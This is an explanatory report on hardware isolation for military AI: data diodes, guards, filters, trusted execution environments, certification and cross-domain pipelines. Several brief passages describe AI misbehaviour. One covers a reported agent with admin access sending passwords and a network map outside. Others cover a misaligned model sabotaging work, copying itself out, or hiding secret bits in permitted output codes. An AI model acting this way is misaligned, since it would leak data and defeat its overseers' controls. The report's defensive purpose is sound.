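# Hardware-enforced isolation for AI on classified and tactical systems

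## Classified networks, tactical systems and the kinds of hardware isolation

Hardware-enforced isolation separates computer systems by physical layout or fixed circuitry, so that a change of software alone should not remove the separation. Governments have long used it to keep secret networks apart from public ones. They now run large AI models on the secret networks, and they want AI on equipment that soldiers take into the field, where an enemy may capture it. The usual alternative is software-only control, in which code on general-purpose processors keeps systems apart. Examples include firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic, and hypervisors, which split one computer into several virtual ones. If an attacker takes over that code, the separation is lost.

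AI creates new reasons to move data into and out of classified networks. A model on a secret network becomes more useful as it gets more data from outside, and its answers often matter most to people who have no access to that network. The model is also a file that an enemy would want to steal.

### Networks sorted by secrecy

In the United States, officials classify information by the damage they expect from a leak. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Two of its lesser provisions bear on AI because people often use language models to compile and summarise information. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and anyone who extracts or summarises classified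 material must carry its markings over to the new document.

The Department of Defense keeps separate networks for different classification levels. According to CSIAC, a department information centre for cybersecurity, the three main ones are NIPRNet for unclassified traffic, SIPRNet for traffic up to Secret, and JWICS for Top Secret material. Other networks serve particular missions and coalition partners. When two networks are connected, the more highly classified one is called the high side and the other the low side, so SIPRNet is the high side to NIPRNet and the low side to JWICS.

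SIPRNet and JWICS are not air-gapped in the strict sense of having no network connection to outside networks, although IBTimes UK described them as air-gapped in *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). The Air Force system ISSE dates from 1988. According to CSIAC, it carries files in both directions between Top Secret and Secret networks, and between Secret and unclassified ones. ISSE is a cross-domain solution, an approved system that moves data between networks of different classification under a fixed policy. Its guard inspects the content and determines whether it may pass. A secret network with a guard at its edge therefore has a connection to the outside, though a narrow one.

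The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sorts cloud services into four Impact Levels in its *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Level 2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data, and customers reach it over the internet. Levels 4 and 5 are for unclassified data that the government restricts, with level 5 the stricter. Level 6 is for information up to Secret. At level 6, the provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from everything else it runs, and users connect through private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits. DISA nonetheless expects a level 6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. A flaw in the commercial software therefore probably exists in the secret copy too, but the separate hardware limits who can reach that flaw.

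Officials also mention an Impact Level 7, which DISA does not list. For anything above Secret, DISA refers customers to clouds that the intelligence community offers. In *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Federal News Network described Level 7 only as supporting "highly restricted data".

### Which models run where in late 2026

The department opened GenAI.mil, an unclassified web portal for its staff, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, so they may handle sensitive data but nothing classified.

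Official statements give less detail about classified networks. In May 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on level 6 and level 7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names the companies but no models. They include model developers and sellers of chips and cloud capacity, and an agreement to deploy AI doesn't establish that any has been deployed. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle told customers its government cloud regions support AI up to Top Secret. This is a vendor's claim about capacity and doesn't specify what runs there.

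On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that users of Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data platform, had the newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok. He said about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, with the rest due to follow by the end of that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic had wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district judge ruled against the department in August, and a second case was still before the appeals court in Washington when Michael spoke.

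According to the public record, ChatGPT and Grok run on at least one classified platform, and several other companies have contracts to follow. The record does not show which model versions run on which networks. The migration also shows how quickly the software on these networks can change. Each replacement requires moving a very large file from a company's systems into a secret network, which crosses the boundary just as an email would.

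(Readers who look for later documents will meet a change of vocabulary. The Pentagon's AI office, which supports Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) cites an executive order under which federal writing uses "Super Intelligence" for what the law still calls AI.)

### Tactical systems

A tactical system is equipment that a unit uses in or near combat, such as a radio, a handheld device, a vehicle computer, a drone or a rugged server in a truck. It operates outside guarded buildings, its links to headquarters are intermittent, and the enemy may capture it.

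Officials have said little about which models run on such equipment, and the May agreements concern networks. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) describes an Air Force effort to bring AI to the "tactical edge", the outermost point where forces operate, but names no model there. Some AI work alongside field units relies on models hosted elsewhere. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that his team had built an AI agent in a tent at Fort Campbell with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, and that it cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The platforms his task force builds on include GenAI.mil and Maven, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An enemy who captures a device gets the model if it runs there, but gets only the hardware, some stored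 data and perhaps a working login if the device connects to a hosted model.

### A running example: drone video and field alerts

For example, an imagery model on a secret network might analyze unclassified video of a road, filmed by a small drone and sent over an unclassified network. The video crosses up to the secret network, where the model picks out vehicles and compares them with classified records of enemy units. When the model finds a match, it produces a short alert, which crosses back down to a unit in the field.

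In a 2014 exercise, Unified Vision, ISSE provided 12 channels of video from an air station in Norway to participants there and in Germany, with less than half a second of delay. CSIAC notes that it linked an unclassified network with a coalition partner's. In *Bridging the gap*, a Nextgov commentary, two employees of Everfox, a company that sells cross-domain products, describe an analyst whose AI tool is on a classified network but needs public imagery. They claim that a cross-domain solution cuts the work from hours to minutes, but they give no measurement. They argue more convincingly that the tool should stay on the classified network because some models learned from classified data and the decisions of others would reveal patterns in military operations.

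### What needs protecting

The first thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Whoever has them can run the model. An enemy with the weights of the imagery model could copy it and also test camouflage against it in private, as many times as it took to find a pattern the model missed.

Prompts and documents can also contain secrets. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory argue in *Securing Intelligence* that organisations with sensitive work should run AI on air-gapped networks, because a commercial cloud provider can see all of its clients' queries. Moving the model inside prevents this, but the organisation must still control which of its own people can see what. Many government systems let a language model search a store of documents before it answers. Collins relays a warning from Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions that such a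 search can give an analyst a document above their clearance unless it strictly enforces classification levels.

An output can also be more sensitive than any of its inputs. In a hypothetical case that Garrett Lee of the chip and software company Broadcom described to MeriTalk, an AI system has maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly controlled. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system answers with a list of weak points that no single document contained. The executive order's compilation rule covers this kind of combination, but here a machine does the compiling at machine speed and nobody has marked the new text.

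The correctness of outputs matters as much as their secrecy. An enemy who can shape what the drone films may be able to hide a column of vehicles, or make one appear where there is none, without access to the secret network. Availability matters too, because an alert that arrives an hour late may be useless. Protective measures often reduce availability, since every inspection takes time and a device that erases itself when it detects tampering may do so by mistake. Restrictions also slow daily work, which gives people a reason to look for ways around the boundary. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems.

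### The attacker

How strong the isolation must be depends on the attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful benchmark in its first draft of requirements for Security Level 5. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, coined that term in 2024 for protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. This attacker can also use state infrastructure and access that its government has built up over decades.

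At $250,000 per person per year, that budget would pay a thousand people for four years and leave nothing for equipment. The inherited access may matter more than the money, because an attacker of this kind may already have people or altered parts inside a supplier before the model arrives. Thiergart and colleagues wrote for commercial AI laboratories close to automating their own research, but their figures fit military networks well enough because the same states want both kinds of secret.

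Insiders pose a different problem because they start with legitimate access, and they may not intend harm. In October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that a contractor from the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code agent, an AI tool that writes and runs software, to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the report, the agent ran for about two months with administrative access and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. NIPRNet is unclassified and connected to the internet, so even if the report is accurate, it is not evidence of a breach on SIPRNet. The case does illustrate how someone in a hurry could expose a network without any action by a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned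 or compromised AI model as an insider that might sabotage work or try to copy itself to an outside system.

Soldiers who capture equipment may have no technical skill, but they can cut its power, open its case and send it to a laboratory run by the thousand experts. Most defences in a data centre assume that an outsider will never get this kind of physical access.

### Two rules for the flow of information

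Two rules from the 1970s describe what a boundary between networks should do. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a rule for secrecy at MITRE, a research organisation that serves the US government, and their colleague Kenneth Biba later reversed it to make a rule for trustworthiness.

In the Bell-LaPadula model, information must not flow to a lower secrecy level. Information may flow from x to y only if C(x) ≤ C(y), where C(x) is the secrecy level of x.

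The Biba model forbids untrusted data from flowing up to higher integrity levels. Information may flow from x to y only if I(x) ≥ I(y), where I(x) is the integrity level of x, meaning how much people may rely on it.

In the drone example, the video is low in secrecy and low in integrity, since anyone on the road could have staged what it shows. The secret network is high in both. Only Biba forbids sending the video up to the network, and only Bell-LaPadula forbids sending the alert down. If both rules are strictly enforced, nothing can cross in either direction and the system is useless.

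Every working system therefore depends on exceptions, which a cross-domain solution handles. It must raise the trust level of the video, for instance by checking its format and rebuilding the file from scratch, and lower the classification of the alert by deciding that this particular message may be released. New model weights also need an exception, because a file from a commercial company is untrusted data moving to a more highly classified network.

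Both rules also assume correct labels, which no hardware can guarantee, and the Pentagon's leadership doubts that it has them. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications" that trap vital data, according to Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August had mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification. Feinberg's remedy is a pilot of AI-aided classification tools, due within 180 days. In the drone example, the alert draws on secret records, so by default it inherits the Secret marking, even if it only tells the unit that there are trucks on the road. With that label it cannot reach a low-side handheld, but labeling it too low may reveal what the classified records contain.

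### Three kinds of isolation

Engineers use "hardware-enforced" for three arrangements that rest on quite different things.

One kind of hardware isolation is the absence of a physical path. An air gap has no connection at all. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, typically because one end has a transmitter and no receiver. An attacker who controls all the software on both sides still cannot send a message back over the link, because the hardware for it is missing. The attacker would have to alter the equipment, get a person to carry the data, or find a covert channel, which is a path such as radio emission that carries information although nobody built it to. This is the plainest meaning of "hardware-enforced", but its scope is narrow. A diode that points up from the drone network to the secret one enforces Bell-LaPadula on that link but not Biba,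 because doctored video passes through it as easily as genuine video.

A hardware filter allows a path between networks but uses a circuit with fixed logic to inspect what travels along it. For example, if an alert may contain only a time, a map reference and a vehicle code, the circuit drops any message that does not fit that pattern. Here, "hardware-enforced" means that the check runs on every message and that software on either network cannot switch it off. Hardware enforcement does not correct a pattern that is too loose, and a compromised model could still hide a few bits of a secret in its choice of permitted codes. If the filter is on a reprogrammable chip, its logic is only as fixed as the procedure for changing it, because anyone who can load a new design into the chip can remove the filter.

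A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory is encrypted and closed to the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It gives up physical separation, so the protected model and an attacker's code may run on the same chip at the same time, kept apart by access checks and secret keys inside that chip. Here "hardware-enforced" means that the manufacturer's circuits enforce the isolation, usually together with low-level software that the manufacturer also supplies. The trusted computing base, everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, is far larger than a diode's, and an outsider can inspect much less of it. Unlike a diode, however, a TEE can protect the weights while the model runs on a machine whose operating system an attacker has compromised.

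Classified networks and tactical systems also face different attackers. Thiergart and colleagues note that the commercial threat models for AI chips with hardware isolation exclude physical attack, which a soldier who captures a server can always attempt. A level 6 cloud can give secret work its own building of machines, but a truck may have room for only one server. Field units therefore have the strongest reason to run secret and ordinary work on the same chip, and they are also the most likely to lose that chip.

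## How a data diode works and what one-way flow guarantees

Most data diodes use light. An ordinary fibre-optic connection has two strands of glass, one for each direction, and each end has a transmitter and a receiver. A diode has one strand, with only a transmitter on the sending side and only a receiver on the receiving side, so the receiving side has nothing that can send light back.

### A file crosses the diode

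Suppose a clip of drone video must move from the unclassified network to the secret one. A program on the sending computer cuts the clip into numbered packets, and a transmitter sends them down an optical fibre as pulses of light. A detector at the other end turns the pulses back into electrical signals. A program on the receiving computer sorts the packets by number and writes the rebuilt clip to disk.

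Makers arrange the optics in different ways. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a Dutch device, an aluminium box with a photocell on the sending side and a single light source on the receiving side. The port with the light source has no light detector. The box contains no firmware, memory or programmable logic, and it comes in 1 and 10 Gbit/s versions. *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (Peters and Borch, 2020) describes a Danish product that is only a small module that plugs into the receiving equipment. It has a light receiver and no emitter.

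A diode can also be a cable. *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks* (Arnold, 2016), a US Army report, describes one called TACDIS, which connects an infantry radio to a soldier's handheld device on a secret network. The cable passes unclassified positions up to that network two or three times a minute.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode built for about $70 from two media converters and an optical splitter. Media converters are boxes that join copper network cable to fibre. The splitter sends half of the light to the receiving converter and the other half back to the sending converter, which will not start a link unless it detects incoming light. Story and den Besten covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape.

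### Why TCP fails and what the proxies do

The looped light solves only the lowest-level problem, because ordinary networking relies on replies at several levels. Before a computer sends anything to a machine on its local network, it normally broadcasts a request for that machine's hardware address and waits for a reply. Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand for two of the programs they tested.

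Most applications use TCP, a protocol in which the two computers exchange opening messages, the receiver acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender retransmits anything that isn't acknowledged. The receiver's replies cannot cross a diode, so a TCP connection never gets past its opening exchange. Traffic on the diode itself has to use something like UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets without requiring a reply. Arnold notes that many defence applications use TCP and would need new code to work this way.

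The usual solution is to put a proxy server on each side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) explains that the sending proxy acts as the TCP server. It completes the handshake with the application, acknowledges the data and forwards it to the one-way link. The receiving proxy opens a new TCP connection to the real destination and passes none of the destination's replies back. Between the proxies, software called a protocol breaker packages the data for the one-way link and may encrypt it or add error correction.

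With proxies in place, a diode can carry ordinary services. The maker's data sheet, Arbit (2024), lists e-mail, file transfer, shared Windows folders, time signals and video streams, with file size limited only by disk space on the proxies. But the sending application gets its acknowledgement from the proxy on its own side, so its log may show a successful delivery even if the file never arrived.

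Since the receiver cannot request a lost packet, the sender has to send redundant data in advance. The simplest method is to send everything twice. Forward error correction is more efficient. The sender computes r repair packets from k data packets, and the receiver can rebuild the data from any k of the k + r packets. For example, UDPcast, an open-source transfer program, can add 16 repair packets to every 128 data packets. This adds 12.5% more traffic and lets the receiver recover from the loss of any 16 packets in each group, but a seventeenth loss makes part of the data unrecoverable.

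### Where the packets go missing

Story and den Besten measured how often such transfers fail. They used two small Intel PCs running Linux and, separately, two Apple Mac minis. In each trial, they sent 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared checksums at both ends. They ran 10,000 trials for each configuration of each program. They first used their own minimal program, with a 44-line core, to find out which packets disappeared.

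The diode rarely caused packet loss. An operating system holds arriving packets in a buffer until the receiving program collects them. If the program is busy writing earlier data, the buffer overflows and the system discards packets. These overflows accounted for 99.99% of the losses on Linux. Of 400,000 Linux trials, 18,484 failed, and all but eight of those failures coincided with an overflow. Everything else, including the fibre and the network cards, lost roughly one packet in 50 million.

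Most of the remedies are therefore in the receiving software, which should collect packets in one thread and write them out in another. Larger packets help on Linux because the program has fewer of them to handle. On the Macs, buffer size mattered most. With small packets at 1 Gbit/s, every transfer failed with a 213-kilobyte buffer and succeeded with an 8.4-megabyte one. An ordinary program can't get the larger buffer on Linux, and Story and den Besten mostly kept to settings that need no administrator rights. A ministry that owns its machines can raise the limit.

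Sending data more slowly, as earlier work had recommended, did not always make transfers more reliable. When the test program collected and wrote data in a single thread, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62% at 500 Mbit/s. Lost packets also tended to be close together, which makes error correction harder because many losses can fall in the same block. Story and den Besten therefore wrote a second program, pydiode, that sends data in groups of 100 packets and by default sends each group twice. Each copy arrives 100 packets after the original, so a burst of losses rarely affects both. The program also pads its output to keep the rate steady and ends with a checksum of the whole transfer.

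The table gives the fastest configuration of each program that had no failures.

| Program and system | Configuration | Time for 1 gigabit |
|---|---|---|
| lidi, Linux | 50% repair data | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, Linux | every group sent twice, no speed limit | 2.35 s |
| Minimal test program, Linux | large packets, separate writing thread, 500 Mbit/s | 2.45 s |
| UDPcast, Linux | 32 repair packets per 128, 750 Mbit/s | 3.98 s |
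| pydiode, macOS | every group sent once, 1 Gbit/s | 1.65 s |
| Minimal test program, macOS | small packets, large buffer, 1 Gbit/s | 1.84 s |

The table omits Netcat, a general-purpose tool that comes with Ubuntu Linux, because only 93.89% of its transfers succeeded and it has no setting that would improve this. It runs in a single thread and adds no repair data. UDPcast without error correction did worse, at 77 to 83%. Lidi, which the French cybersecurity agency publishes, reached 99.29% with its default of 2% repair data.

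### What a $100,000 diode adds

Story and den Besten cite commercial prices above $100,000, more than a thousand times the cost of their parts. They could not compare reliability because vendors publish no figures for it, so there is no public evidence that an expensive diode loses fewer files.

The homemade diode's receiving converter still has a working transmitter behind the electrical tape, and anyone who can touch it could peel off the tape and plug in a second fibre. The Arbit module has no such transmitter. A buyer may also be paying for supported proxy software, an independent evaluation and delivery by hand. Arnold blames part of the cost on the lack of a common standard, which leaves each maker with its own proprietary system.

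### What each direction guarantees

The sending network gets nothing back over the link, so nothing that happens on the receiving network can affect it that way. This protects the receiver's secrecy, because someone who watches the sending end learns nothing about the receiving network. It also protects the sender's integrity, because even someone who controls the whole receiving network cannot change anything on the sending one. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh point out that both protections are always present but that customers usually need only one.

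| The diode points | Impossible over this link | Still possible over this link |
|---|---|---|
| Into the high side | Secrets leave | Hostile or false data enters |
| Out of the high side | Commands or malware enter | Secrets leave |

In the drone example, the video link points into the high side. If an enemy gets hold of the unclassified network and sends a video file that exploits a flaw in the decoding software, their code could run on the secret network and delete records or make the model ignore a certain kind of truck. The code can't send the model weights back through the diode, and the enemy can't tell over that link whether the attack worked. This makes the attack harder, since many intrusions proceed by trial and error. However, the enemy can prepare code that needs no further instructions, and stolen data might still leave by another route, such as a USB stick.

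If the only link points out of the high side and carries the alerts, nobody on the field network can use it to attack the model or feed it false video, but the model gets no live video either. The optics transmit a piece of the weights the same way they transmit an alert, so a corrupt insider or a compromised model could send out either.

Outward links suit sites that mainly need to send data. Peters and Borch give the example of a nuclear plant that exports its logs to an outside analyst and accepts no data in return. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh mention police and intelligence agencies that receive intercepted telephone traffic through inward links, which suit sites that mainly need to collect data.

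### When the model has to answer

The imagery model has to do both, so it needs a second path. A person can read the alert on one screen and type it into another system, or burn it to a disc. Arnold found that this was often the standard method, although it is slow and prone to error. A security officer has to review anything that goes down to an unclassified network, and Arnold reports anecdotal evidence that officers hold material back when they are unsure.

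The other possibility is a second diode that points down. Arnold describes this too and concedes that it may appear to defeat the purpose, but some guarantees survive. Each link still carries data only one way, so nobody can send secrets out through the import link or commands in through the export link. The entry and exit points can be separate machines, with different staff and different checks.

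Taken together, however, the two networks lose both guarantees. An enemy on the unclassified network can put instructions into the video for compromised software on the high side to act on, then read the results in the alerts. This creates a loop between the networks, though it may be slower and clumsier than a normal connection. The Fox security claims hold only if the networks are connected solely by diodes that point the same way, so they don't cover an opposed pair. Chan and Zhou call it "highly uncertain" whether a diode with a reverse channel keeps its advantage over a firewall. Secrecy then depends on whatever inspects the outgoing alerts, and on how well the high side separates the machines that receive video from those that send alerts.

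### Importing a model, and updating it

A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each is about a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Importing it takes 8,000 seconds (2 hours 13 minutes) at 1 Gbit/s and 800 seconds (a little over 13 minutes) at 10 Gbit/s. Sending everything twice doubles both times. At the speeds that Story and den Besten measured on their gigabit link, lidi would need about 3 hours 35 minutes and pydiode on Linux about 5 hours 15 minutes. None of these times is a serious obstacle for a file that changes every few months. If a 10 Gbit/s diode pointed outward, however, someone could steal the weights through it in about 13 minutes.

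Reliability is harder to judge. Story and den Besten sent one gigabit in each trial, and a one-terabyte file is 8,000 times as large. If each gigabit has a 99.99% chance of arriving intact and failures are independent, the whole file has only a 45% chance. Even 10,000 trials without a failure amount to 1.25 terabytes, slightly more than one import of that size.

In practice, the sender cuts the file into pieces, gives each a checksum and sends the full set several times. With a tool as unreliable as netcat, one pass of 8,000 pieces would leave about 490 missing. About 30 would still be missing after a second pass, and after a fourth there would be roughly a one in ten chance that any piece was still missing. A model file needs more care than a video stream because it may not load if a piece is missing, whereas a viewer can tolerate a lost frame.

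Updates have to work the same way. A computer normally reports which versions it has and downloads what it lacks. Behind an inward diode it can't send that report, so staff on the low side must keep their own record of what the high side runs and push complete packages to it. If the record is wrong, nobody on the low side will see an error message.

The diode also blocks error reports from the model. If the model crashes after an update, the supplier learns of it only when somebody on the high side reports it through an approved route. The checksum at the end of a transfer shows the receiver that a file arrived damaged, but the sender never sees the result. In one UDPcast trial, the receiving program waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet, until Story and den Besten ran the sending program again. They controlled both machines, but an operator with access only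 to the low side would have seen nothing wrong.

Arnold adds that anything sent while the receiver is down is lost. He lists remedies such as parallel diodes and multiple receivers, but says none of them guarantees delivery.

### How a return path comes back

A diode blocks return traffic only on its own fibre, so a second connection anywhere between the two networks can still carry data back. To automate their trials, Story and den Besten ran an ordinary two-way cable directly between the sending and receiving computers on their test bench, and both machines were also on the campus network. This was harmless in an experiment on packet loss, but in a secret installation the same cable would make the diode pointless, even though the diode itself would work perfectly.

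Well-meaning staff can easily make similar mistakes. An administrator who wants to manage both proxies from one desk might put their management ports on a shared network. A backup server connected to both sides, or one computer hosting both proxies as virtual machines, would also create a path around the diode. An installer could fit the diode backwards. Staff would probably notice quickly because the video would stop, but until they did, data could leave the secret network.

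The power supply can also be a return path. The sending-side port of the Fox diode shines light back towards the sending network to keep the link up. If software on the receiving network could switch the diode's power on and off, that light would flicker, and an accomplice on the sending side could read the flickers as bits. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh therefore require a power supply that the receiving network cannot control.

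### Flaws in the proxies

The published vulnerabilities concern the equipment around the optics. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described one in *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014). The flaw was in the web page that administrators used to manage the proxy server. A remote attacker could exploit it through a hostile web page that made a logged-in administrator's browser send commands to the server. MITRE's vulnerability record, *Fox-IT DataDiode Appliance CSRF*, says attackers could use this to create new administrator accounts. Fox-IT fixed the flaw in release 1.7.2.

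Such an attacker still couldn't send light backward through the diode. But with control of the sending proxy, they could alter files or block them before they crossed. A final checksum would not reveal the change, because the attacker could compute a new one for the altered file.

The data diode entries in Arbit's public list of known vulnerabilities include the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging component. A listing does not prove that the product was exploitable, but the diode module has no software, so the entry can only concern the proxy servers. The usual attack on Log4j makes the victim's server fetch code from the attacker's machine. A receiving proxy behind a diode could not complete that request, but a sending proxy connected to the internet could.

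The receiving proxy is more exposed to attack because it must process whatever the low side sends. A larger program gives an attacker more places to look for a flaw. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode and 7,709 in UDPcast. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own but relies on outside components that add another 887,355.

### What an EAL7 certificate covers

Buyers often look for a Common Criteria certificate. Under this international standard, a maker writes a document, called a security target, describing what its product should do, and an approved laboratory checks the claim. The checks become stricter from Evaluation Assurance Level 1 (EAL1) to Level 7 (EAL7). A "+" after the number means that the maker added requirements not included in that level.

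EAL7 requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal high-level design and a complete mapping from the design to the finished product. The evaluators must also test the product independently and search it methodically for weaknesses. A diode's policy is short: information may flow from the sender to the receiver but not back. Chan and Zhou wrote in 2022 that diodes were the only devices to have reached this level. This is probably due largely to their simplicity, since a device with no software or settings leaves little to prove.

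The German information security office, BSI (2026), renewed the Arbit diode's certificate in February 2026, and it runs until February 2031. Arbit tests every unit it makes, and the laboratory ran its own functional and penetration tests. The laboratory concluded that the device, when used in its intended environment, resists attackers with high attack potential, the standard's top category.

The certification depends heavily on that environment. BSI's conditions include an installer trained to prevent signal leaks, a fixed supply voltage, and protection from physical access and outside influences such as radiation. If the customer ignores these conditions, the certificate in effect lapses. The condition on physical access is already broken if an enemy captures a truck with a diode in it.

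The evaluation also covers much less than most customers buy. Peters and Borch define the product as the plug-in module alone, with the transfer software as an optional extra. They also exclude availability, so a diode that delivered nothing would still satisfy the policy. Arbit's data sheet puts the EAL7+ badge beside features of the full product that the laboratory did not evaluate, such as a web interface, 64 data channels and proxies on Linux. In its announcement of the new certificate, Arbit does state that the certification applies to the hardware platform. It also claims "no covert channels", which is reasonable for the optics but would be too strong for an installation with a shared power supply or management network.

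Other countries automatically recognise the Arbit certificate only up to EAL2 under the wider international agreement, and up to EAL4 under the European one. An American buyer who wants EAL7 assurance therefore has to trust the German evaluation or repeat it. Either way, the buyer has to examine the proxies, the cabling and the contents of the files separately.

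## Filters and guards that inspect what crosses the boundary

A cross-domain solution usually combines one-way links, such as diodes, with a guard and several filters that inspect what crosses. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against thinking of such a solution as one appliance between two networks that removes the risk. The NCSC now prefers to describe a pipeline of functions, each of which adds some confidence in the data. It will gradually retire its older design patterns for import and export, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

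### A video clip goes through the pipeline

Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) gives the fullest public description of the steps a cross-domain solution should take with everything that arrives. Its rules can be applied to the clip of drone video being sent up to the secret network.

The solution first confirms that the clip comes from an approved sender. It then performs a protocol break, replacing the sender's connection with a new one, as the proxies around a diode do. No packet from the drone network goes further, so an attack that relies on malformed packets stops here. Encryption must also end here, because a filter cannot inspect encrypted data.

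That last rule is hard to apply to AI model weights. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for weights to be encrypted from their origin and decrypted only inside the AI chip, but a guard that follows the Australian rule has to open the file on the way. The importing organisation can either let the guard see the weights, which creates another place where they could be stolen, or let through a file that nobody has inspected.

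Next, a filter checks the clip's format against a schema, a written description of what a valid file looks like. For video, this might cover the file type, the resolution, the frame rate and whether the sizes declared in the header match the data that follows. The solution blocks everything by default and passes only what fits the schema.

The filters then rebuild the file. For the clip, a program can decode every frame into pixels and encode a new video from them. This removes anything hidden in unused parts of the original but keeps the road and the trucks. For a document, the program writes a clean copy without any elements that the format's specification doesn't allow. It also has to unpack archives and embedded files and process each one separately. The schema check works best after this step because the rebuilt file has a standard layout.

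Rebuilding is also the step most exposed to attack, because a complicated program has to open a file that an enemy may have made. The Australian guidance therefore calls for resetting this software to a clean state between sessions and using one-way links inside the solution, so that an attacker who takes over one filter cannot easily keep control of it or bypass the next.

A policy check determines whether a valid file may go to its destination. It looks at the source, the size and the amount of traffic, and for fixed-format messages it also reads the classification field. If no automatic rule settles the matter, a person reviews the file.

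An orchestration engine runs the filters in sequence and confirms before release that every step took place. myctrl.tools' *AC-4(29) Filter Orchestration Engines* reproduces the US federal requirement that each filter must finish without errors and in the correct order. The Australian guidance suggests that the release step check a signature from the engine. The solution also logs each decision so that investigators can later establish what crossed and why.

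If a component fails, the solution should normally block all traffic until someone repairs it. When it rejects a file, it should not tell the low side why, even if the sender is an honest drone operator, because an attacker could use the explanation to improve the next attempt.

Traffic in each direction takes a separate path with different filters. Filters on the upward path mainly check for malicious content, while those on the downward path mainly check for secrets.

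### What a protocol filtering diode puts into hardware

A protocol filtering diode is a one-way link that also does some of this inspection in a circuit. Owl Cyber Defense (2026), an American maker, says such a device performs the protocol break, validation and reconstruction entirely in hardware. The company announced in February that the US government had validated one of its products, which runs at up to 100 Gbit/s, but the announcement includes no test results. Owl Cyber Defense's *Beyond Basic Isolation* places the filter in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

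Circuits work well for checking data with a fixed layout. If the first four bytes of a message hold a time and the next eight hold a map reference, the chip can compare each value with a permitted range as the bytes arrive, then write a new message that contains only those values. The chip does this without an operating system that an attacker could exploit.

A PDF is much harder to check. It may contain compressed sections, other files, and references to earlier and later parts of the document, so a filter needs a lot of memory and code to follow them. Video falls in between, because a circuit can check the packets that carry it, but valid packets may contain a malformed frame.

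File parsing, malware scans, orchestration, human review and the proxies on each side usually stay in software. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions* describes a product in which hardware enforces the direction of transfer, ordinary programs send and collect the data, and a separate orchestration engine handles validation. A buyer told that a transfer is "hardware-enforced" should ask which of these steps the hardware performs.

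Hardware filters may also cost less to own. Cross-domain solutions need regular patches for the whole life of the weapon or network they serve. In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, which presents the US Defense Department's view, Adam (2024) says that an FPGA version can substantially reduce this long-term cost in many weapon systems. However, hardware filters are less flexible, since a new message format may require a new circuit design and new tests.

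### Raise the Bar

In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements under a programme called Raise the Bar. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* states that the programme covers every cross-domain solution that protects classified US government information and every one sold for export. Adam adds that the office updates the requirements each year and that a solution must be on its approved list before anyone can deploy it.

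The requirements are on Intelink, a government information service with separate unclassified, Secret and Top Secret versions. Adam lists the documents by title, including a main design document dated July 2022 and another for one-way taps and diodes, but outsiders cannot check a product against the text.

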